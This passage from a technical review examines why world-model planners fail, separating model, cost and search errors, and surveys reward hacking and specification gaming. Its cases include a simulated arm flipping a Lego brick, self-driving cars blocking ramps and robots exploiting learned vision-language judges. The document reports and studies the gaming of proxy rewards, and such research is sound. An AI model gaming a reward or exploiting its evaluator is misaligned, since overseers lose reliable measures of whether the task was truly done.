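Success can also fall as the search gets longer, because the planner gets better at minimising a predicted cost that no longer reflects the task. To find out whether the model or the cost function is responsible, a designer can execute the plans from successive rounds of the search and compute the cost of their real outcomes. If the predicted cost keeps falling while the real cost rises, the model is at fault. If the real cost also falls but the plans get worse at the task, the cost function is at fault.

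*VIScore* (2026) lists three conditions for successful planning: the model must predict accurately enough for the task, different actions must lead to distinguishable predictions, and few candidates should have a lower cost than the recorded actions. If the recorded actions reached the goal and many candidates still have a lower cost, something is probably wrong with the predictions or the cost.

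### Comparing a failure with a success

The final test compares the cost of a failed outcome with that of a successful one. Suppose the model's predictions are exact. If the failure has the lower cost, the cost function is wrong, because even a perfect search would choose the failure. If the failure has the higher cost, the search missed the better option. With a learned model, the designer has to make this comparison for both real and predicted outcomes.

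| Lower cost, real outcomes | Lower cost, predicted outcomes | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | Cost |
| Success | Failure | Model |
| Success | Success | Search |

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2026) examines individual decisions that LeWM's planner made in failed Cube trials. In one trial, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while another candidate would have brought it within 1.49 cm and succeeded. The cost of the real outcomes was lower for the failed plan (207) than for the successful one (345), so the objective was at fault. In another trial, the cost of the real outcomes was correctly higher for the failed plan (227) than for the successful one (81). But the model's predictions gave the failed plan a cost of 2.87 and the successful one a cost of 55, so the model was at fault. The same planner can therefore fail for different reasons in different trials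 of one task.

The successful outcome should not be the goal image itself, because its distance from itself is always zero and the comparison could never reveal a bad cost. The two outcomes should also be ones the planner had to choose between. In the example of two squares and a gap, a greedy planner's first move is a choice between the covering block, with a pixel cost of 8, and a single correct square, with a cost of 16, so the wrong move has the lower cost. Comparing the covering block with the finished scene, which has a cost of 0, would miss this and suggest that the search was at fault.

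### A planner that moved away from its goal

Singh applied several of these tests to a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. A natural explanation would be that the model's predictions get worse with distance.

Singh tested the model by having it predict recorded sequences from their recorded actions. Singh divided the model's error by the error of a prediction in which nothing moves, so a value of 1 would mean that the model was no better than assuming a still scene. This relative error was 0.09 at 25 steps and 0.19 at 75. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, a third of the range over which the model had proved useful. The test does not show that the model was equally accurate for the actions the planner chose, which may differ from the recorded ones.

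The next test compared real positions without any planning. Singh encoded pictures of them and measured the latent distance between 7,140 pairs.

| True distance between positions | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises quickly at first, levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. Even a slight fall can make the planner favour the wrong direction. Consistent with this, in 26 of its 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

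The features still contained the agent's position. A linear formula fitted to 350 positions recovered 150 others with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and an average error of 1.7 units. Singh could therefore use the straight-line distance between recovered positions as a new cost. A second new cost used a small network that learned, without being given positions, to predict how many steps separated two images in a recording.

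Singh tested each cost in 50 trials with goals 100 steps away, leaving the encoder and the world model unchanged. The last column shows results from the same test with the weights from the original LeWM release.

| Cost | Success, Singh's model | Success, original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 34% |

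With Singh's model, replacing only the cost raised success from 26% to 98%, so the same predictions were good enough for almost every goal. The planner still reached 92% of goals when it had 50 steps instead of 150.

Singh argues that the learned cost did best because it measures reachability. For pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them. Latent distance was 4% lower for those pairs, and the distance between recovered positions cannot reflect the wall. The explanation is plausible, but the learned cost led the position cost by only five trials out of 50, which could be due to chance.

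With the original weights, the learned cost instead did much worse than the simpler one. Singh attributes this to training the network on features of real images, when the planner uses it on predicted features. The network's error was higher on predicted features than on real ones, by 3% with Singh's model and by 74% with the original weights. Training on both kinds of features reduced the 74% to 11%, but the 34% in the table already includes this improvement, so the mismatch may not be the whole explanation. The planner may also have found predicted features for which the network gave a cost that was much too low.

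Singh's evidence comes from one environment, with one training run per model. You et al. found the same fault on TwoRoom and confirmed it with exact predictions, which strengthens the diagnosis for that task. The cost may not be the main problem in other tasks, as the Reacher correlations show.

### When the planner exploits the model

Even when the cost ranks real outcomes well enough, a planner can fail through model exploitation, by choosing actions for which the model wrongly predicts a good result. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measure it with the model-simulator gap:

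Δ = L_env − L_model

Here L_model is the cost of the predicted outcome and L_env is the cost of the real outcome of the same actions. If a plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a real cost of 9, the gap is 8. Both terms use the same cost function, so a large gap reveals a prediction error.

The researchers used DINO-WM to plan routes through a maze. When the planner improved its actions by following the gradient, the predicted cost fell but the real cost did not. With the cross-entropy method, the two costs were almost the same. The researchers then tried two ways of retraining the model. One added the real outcomes of the planner's attempts to the training data. The other, adversarial training, slightly altered recorded features and actions in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to predict correctly anyway.

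| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on the planner's attempts | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Adversarial training raised success on all three tasks without changing the cost function, so the model had caused many of the failures. Adding data from the planner's attempts helped only in the maze. Adversarial training also made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which left fewer false minima where gradient planning could get stuck.

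The cross-entropy method can also exploit errors in the model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the method's plan after every round of the search. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, success with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard search, while the real cost rose after round 11.

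The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved. On the 61 problems where the two plans' predicted costs could be compared, the failing plan always had the lower cost. Predicted cost was also about as low for plans that failed as for plans that succeeded, so it was almost useless for predicting failure.

The problem came from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. DINO-WM learned both, so it underestimated how much an action would change the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, with the same cost function and search.

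Tian, Wen and Li also found a remedy that does not require correcting the data. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would connect them. If the estimate does not match the planned actions, the planner adds a penalty, which raised success to 76%. The penalty changes the planning cost even though the fault is in the model, so better results from a new cost do not always prove that the original cost scored real outcomes wrongly.

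In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved earlier in the search. The cross-entropy method lost none in the maze, which agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' result for that task. With LeWM on TwoRoom, it lost only 7%, so model exploitation cannot explain most of the failures on distant goals in TwoRoom.

Replanning can hide this kind of failure. In the standard Wall test, which stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent plan again, the agent succeeded 88% of the time without the penalty and 89% with it.

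### Why better prediction need not mean better control

A low prediction error does not rule out a bad model. Suppose two plans have true costs of 4 and 5. If one model predicts 7 and 8, the squared error is 9 for each plan, but the planner still chooses the plan with the lower true cost. If another model predicts 4.6 and 4.4, the squared error is 0.36 for each plan, but the planner chooses the wrong one.

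A model is trained to predict the next state, but the planner needs it to choose good actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this difference objective mismatch. It concerns the model's training objective, so it can cause failures even if the planning cost is right.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared prediction quality with control performance for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. It measured prediction quality by likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to what actually happened. On data from expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On data that covered the full range of states, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship.

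They also deliberately changed only the last layer of one cart-and-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, and cut its reward from 176 to 98 while its likelihood rose slightly. A small change in a few important predictions was enough to spoil the plan. As a remedy, they tested giving more weight in training to states near the best route, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing that route in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies and reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

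In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the training term that keeps LeWM's features from collapsing. Its prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success fell on every task. Singh reports that success on distant goals falls as prediction accuracy rises, but in the published figures the most accurate model was not the worst planner. The models with one-step errors of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 succeeded in 80%, 14% and 26% of trials.

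Tian and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark, VP2, to measure how useful video-prediction models are for control. It gives every model the same tasks, planner and cost function. In the pushing tasks, a version of the FitVid model had the best scores on three standard measures of video quality and succeeded 67% of the time. A version of the SVG′ model scored worse on all three but succeeded 80% of the time.

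In a task of opening a sliding door, changing how SVG′ was trained improved its score on one of these measures, Fréchet video distance, from 22.5 to 4.9 (lower is better), but success fell from 58% to 10%. A sharp picture can still mislead a planner; in one example, a model predicted that the slide would move by itself. However, the same measure tracked success well when the robot had to push an upright block off a table.

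VP2 also includes a planner that uses the true simulator. Its success rate shows how much a better model could help, and any remaining failures must come from the cost or the search. On the task of pushing a blue button, planners with learned models succeeded almost as often as the one with the simulator. They succeeded much less often than it did on the object-pushing tasks and the other desk tasks, so better predictions could still have helped there.

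The researchers also used the simulator to tune the planner and the cost. For the desk tasks, they tried five weights, from 1 to 10,000, for the success classifier that supplements the pixel cost, and 10 worked best with exact predictions. This makes the test of the simulator fair, but a model that makes errors might work better with a different weight. The cost can still affect how models rank. *iVideoGPT* (2024) attributes its model's weak result on the sliding-door task partly to the model's limitations and partly to flaws in the benchmark's measure of success.

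## What does this case show about proxy objectives in general?

When a planner covers two small blocks with one large one, it lowers its cost without getting closer to the tower in the picture. Many other systems score well on a proxy objective and badly on the real goal. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

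### Wrong optimum or wrong ranking

A proxy has a wrong optimum if its best-scoring outcome is not the one the designer wants. For example, if circling in a boat-racing game earns more points than finishing the race, even a perfect player will circle.

A proxy can also have the right optimum but misrank the other outcomes. The pixel cost mostly fails this way. It is zero only when the predicted image matches the goal image exactly, and a scene that matches exactly is usually the right one. But among unfinished towers, it can give a covering block a lower cost than a correctly placed small block.

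The pixel cost's optimum is also unreliable when different scenes produce the same image, as the two touching squares and the long block do. The planner may then choose the wrong scene even after a complete search.

Misranking matters most when the planner cannot reach the optimum. A greedy planner cannot finish the tower on its first move, so its lowest-cost option may be the covering block. The same problem arises when a planner's horizon is too short for any of its predictions to reach the end of the task, or when it has too few actions to finish, as may have happened in the perfect-model test in *Know Thyself*. The cost therefore has to give the goal the best score and also correctly rank the outcomes the planner will choose between.

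### What more search does

Predicting further ahead can correct misranking by letting the planner's predictions reach the finished scene. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* describes a planner that replanned after every step but compared short predictions with a distant goal. Extending its predictions from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 52%.

Trying more candidates at the same depth does not help a greedy block planner, and it can make the wrong choice more likely. In the two-square example, a rough search might place the covering block one column off, which gives it the same cost as a correct square. A thorough search finds the covering block's exact position, which halves its cost, while the cost of a single correct square cannot go any lower.

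Extra candidates also help little if they all lead to the same result. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested a robot policy that proposed several actions and chose among them with a learned value estimate. In 82% of states, all the candidates had the same outcome. Even choosing with hindsight raised success by only 1.4 percentage points, and the learned estimate did 1.66 points worse than choosing at random.

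When a learned model or judge supplies the scores, a wider search also makes the planner more likely to choose a bad plan that was scored too high. Suppose one plan has a true value of 2 and the judge scores it exactly. All the other plans have a true value of 0, but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them scores above 2 is about 21% if there are 10 of them and 90% if there are 100.

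*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this effect to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and notes later evidence that deeper tree search with learned values can make decisions worse. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found a related problem when it compared planning scores with real outcomes on four tasks. On three of the tasks, the scores were better than a random choice but were least reliable for the candidates in the search's final round, from which the planner chooses.

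### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues define safety strictly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

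Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

The same test shows what is wrong with weighting objects by area. Suppose a scene has three equally important blocks that cover 16, 4 and 4 pixels. If all three contrast equally with the background, placing the large block correctly reduces the pixel cost twice as much as placing both small ones, even though two correct blocks are better than one.

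The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. If the two rewards rank policies differently, some shift raises one reward and lowers the other.

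The result holds even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently from one another, there is a useful unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one.

The block tower illustrates both results. Suppose only an exact copy counts as success and no two scenes look alike. If the outcome of every plan is certain, the pixel cost is unhackable, because success has a cost of 0 and every failure has a higher cost. But suppose outcomes are uncertain, and one robot completes the two-square scene 20% of the time and otherwise leaves it empty. Its average cost is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. Another robot that always stops after placing the covering block has a lower cost, 8, even though it never succeeds.

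The definition does not capture the greedy failure. When outcomes are certain, the pixel cost passes the test for complete plans, but a greedy planner goes wrong because it ranks single moves. The definition also counts some reversals that may never matter, such as those involving a complicated plan that is better than its score suggests but unlikely to be found by any search. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

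### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that includes only some of the attributes a person values. In its model, more of each attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

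One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the system maximises only the first two and shifts resources evenly, utility rises to 20, when every attribute is 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the first two are about 7.07 and the others are zero.

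A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and the feasible states above any level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable.

The model fits pixel-cost failures that involve things the camera does not record, such as a block hidden behind another. But it does not explain the covering failure, because the gap between the squares is in full view and the pixel cost counts it. The theorems also assume that the robot eventually reaches the best possible proxy score, or gets arbitrarily close to it. A block planner that did so would match the goal image exactly and usually build the right tower. The theorem about unlimited losses does not apply,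 because a misbuilt tower can do only limited harm.

One of their remedies is to regularly give the robot a new proxy based on the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that a person can keep gaining utility this way, as long as the robot does not waste resources or change the world too quickly between updates. The intermediate goal images in *V-JEPA 2* already work in a similar way, because each new image replaces the old objective.

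### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a designer chooses a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions of a chosen base policy. They say reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

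In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys when cars drove normally. A policy trained to maximise it made self-driving cars block the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. When the researchers penalised the policy for departing from ordinary driving, the true reward rose to −1,150, better than under the base policy.

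Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

G_true ≥ (1/r) · (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here G_true and G_proxy are the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is instead 25, the bound is −1.25, so it no longer guarantees improvement.

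This guarantee is of little use to a planner that searches widely. Suppose the base policy drops blocks at random and the cross-entropy method narrows the choice to a thousandth of the possible drops. Then χ² is 999. With the same correlation, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds about 19 standard deviations.

The definition also gives an odd result for the tower experiment. Random drops would almost never rebuild a tower, whereas the planner with the pixel cost and perfect simulator usually succeeded. The planner was therefore not reward hacking if random drops are the base policy, even though the pixel cost made it fail on some towers. It counts as reward hacking only when compared with a more successful base policy, such as the object oracle. The definition is more useful for judging whether a system would have done better without optimisation than for explaining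 why the planner failed on a single tower.

### The robot that flipped the brick

A well-known case of specification gaming also involves stacking. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to put one Lego brick on another. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the agent received a reward of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it.

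While these rewards were being designed, one version led the agent to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues explain that the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Google DeepMind (2020) adds that this point was on the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. A reply in the comments on *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* says that the agent received a fixed reward once that face was above 3 cm, and no more for raising it higher.

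If the rewards had their published values, the flipped brick is another case of misranking. Flipping the brick earned as much as holding it correctly and was easier, although stacking it earned four times as much. In a second failure, the agent would not stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. A block planner faces a similar barrier when removing a covering block would raise its cost.

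The two cases differ in where the mistake came from and how easily a designer can correct it. Popov and colleagues wrote their reward by hand for one task, and correcting the reference point would fix it. The pixel cost is a general formula that works for many goal images but fails when a scene lets the planner lower the cost without reaching the goal. The arm's behaviour was stored in a trained network, so the researchers had to retrain it after changing the reward, whereas a planner searches afresh for every goal and a new cost takes effect immediately. Popov and colleagues gave their agent the true positions of the bricks and the arm still exploited the reward, so describing a scene by its objects does not prevent this sort of error.

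*Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019) combines features of both cases. Its agent learned to copy a pictured block structure and received a reward of 1 for a complete copy. One version also rewarded each increase in the share of the goal's area that the blocks covered. If the agent could choose a large block, it would earn the full area reward at once by covering both squares and the gap, because this reward doesn't penalize covering the gap. A correct copy would earn the same area reward plus 1 for completion. Without discounting, an agent that learned to maximize its total reward would therefore prefer the correct copy, but a greedy agent would still choose the large block.

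### Learned judges of imagined outcomes

Some recent planners score plans with a learned model instead of by distance to a goal image. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose the robot's next target, but such a model can also score a predicted video. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a world model predicts the outcomes of several candidate plans, a vision-language model estimates how far each one advances the written task, and the robot executes the highest-scoring plan.

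Papers disagree on how well these judges work. *WorldGym* (2025), which used GPT-4o to decide whether robots in generated videos had succeeded, reports high accuracy. *RoboReward* (2026) describes serious mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 robotics model, on recordings of real robots. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

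Generated video contains errors that real recordings do not. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and warned it about three of them: objects that move without being touched, objects that keep moving towards the goal after the arm withdraws, and goal states that appear after a sudden jump. The judge had to state what caused the outcome before deciding whether the task had succeeded.

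A planner can also fail when its cost function correctly scores a video that mispredicts what will happen. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp imagined video in which the tip of a robot arm reached its target, although the action failed when the arm carried it out. A blurrier video from a corrected model led the planner to the best available action. The planner measured the tip's distance from the target in both cases, so the failure came from the prediction.

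Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, compared judges trained on imagined and recorded videos. Each judge had to choose the best of five short action sequences. With only the first image, the instruction and the actions, it chose correctly 30% of the time. Adding an imagined video raised this to 33%, and adding a recording of the real outcome raised it to 51%. Better predictions would therefore help a lot, but even with the recording, the judge missed the best sequence about half the time.

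The clearest evidence that robots exploit such judges comes from training policies, not planning. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using learned models that score camera images against an instruction. They counted a trial as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17% of trials and made this mistake in 14%.

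| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A designer who watched only the success rate would have thought training with either learned model was going well. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training.

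Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above most other failures. Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard model of training that limits how far the policy can change. In this model, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β sets the strength of the limit, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above that of the attempts it can replace. Both successes and wrong-object failures met this condition.

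Luo and colleagues did not test a planner, but in their data a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only about 54% of the time. A planner that used these scores to choose between one of each would therefore probably open the wrong drawer almost half the time, even if it predicted both outcomes perfectly.

### Is it an engineering problem?

Many researchers treat failures like these as faults that better components will remove. *Grounded World Model* (2026) predicts outcomes in a feature space that already links video with language, so a user can describe the goal in words, without the irrelevant details a photograph would include. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false positives from a vision-language judge by accepting a success only when the judge's probability for "yes" was above 0.8. Earlier experiments also support this view. Object masks and an object-level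 comparison prevented most of the pixel oracle's tower failures, and changing only the cost function solved most of the distant TwoRoom tasks.

Luo and colleagues also fixed their reward model. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, rendered the images again and scored those, so moving the wrong object earned no reward. In a block-stacking task, ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. Training with the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object other than the named one moved, did not work for the drawers because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers slightly.

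The theorem from Skalse and colleagues does not refute the engineering view. It shows that a proxy is safe for every possible policy only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally, but a robot only has to do well with the policies or plans it is likely to find. Skalse and colleagues accept that designers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. For block towers, engineering seems to solve most of the problem, because the simulator records where every block is and designers can check each new cost against the true result.

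A new judge is still a proxy, however, and a robot can exploit its errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with an unadapted vision-language model as the judge. The model often reported success too early, and the policy exploited these errors and never learned the task. Kong and colleagues trained a second network to recognise when their judge overrated a plan. Using this network to select training examples for a robot policy raised the policy's success rate by only 1.47 percentage points.

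These repairs also relied on knowing what really happened. Kong and colleagues used 32,000 simulated attempts paired with imagined videos, and *VLAW* checked its threshold against 40 hand-labelled attempts. Luo and colleagues' repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back. Their method for predicting whether a reward will go wrong needs someone to sort between 120 and 512 of the robot's initial attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. Sorting is easy when the task is to open a particular drawer, but much harder when people cannot readily tell from the result whether the robot did what they wanted.
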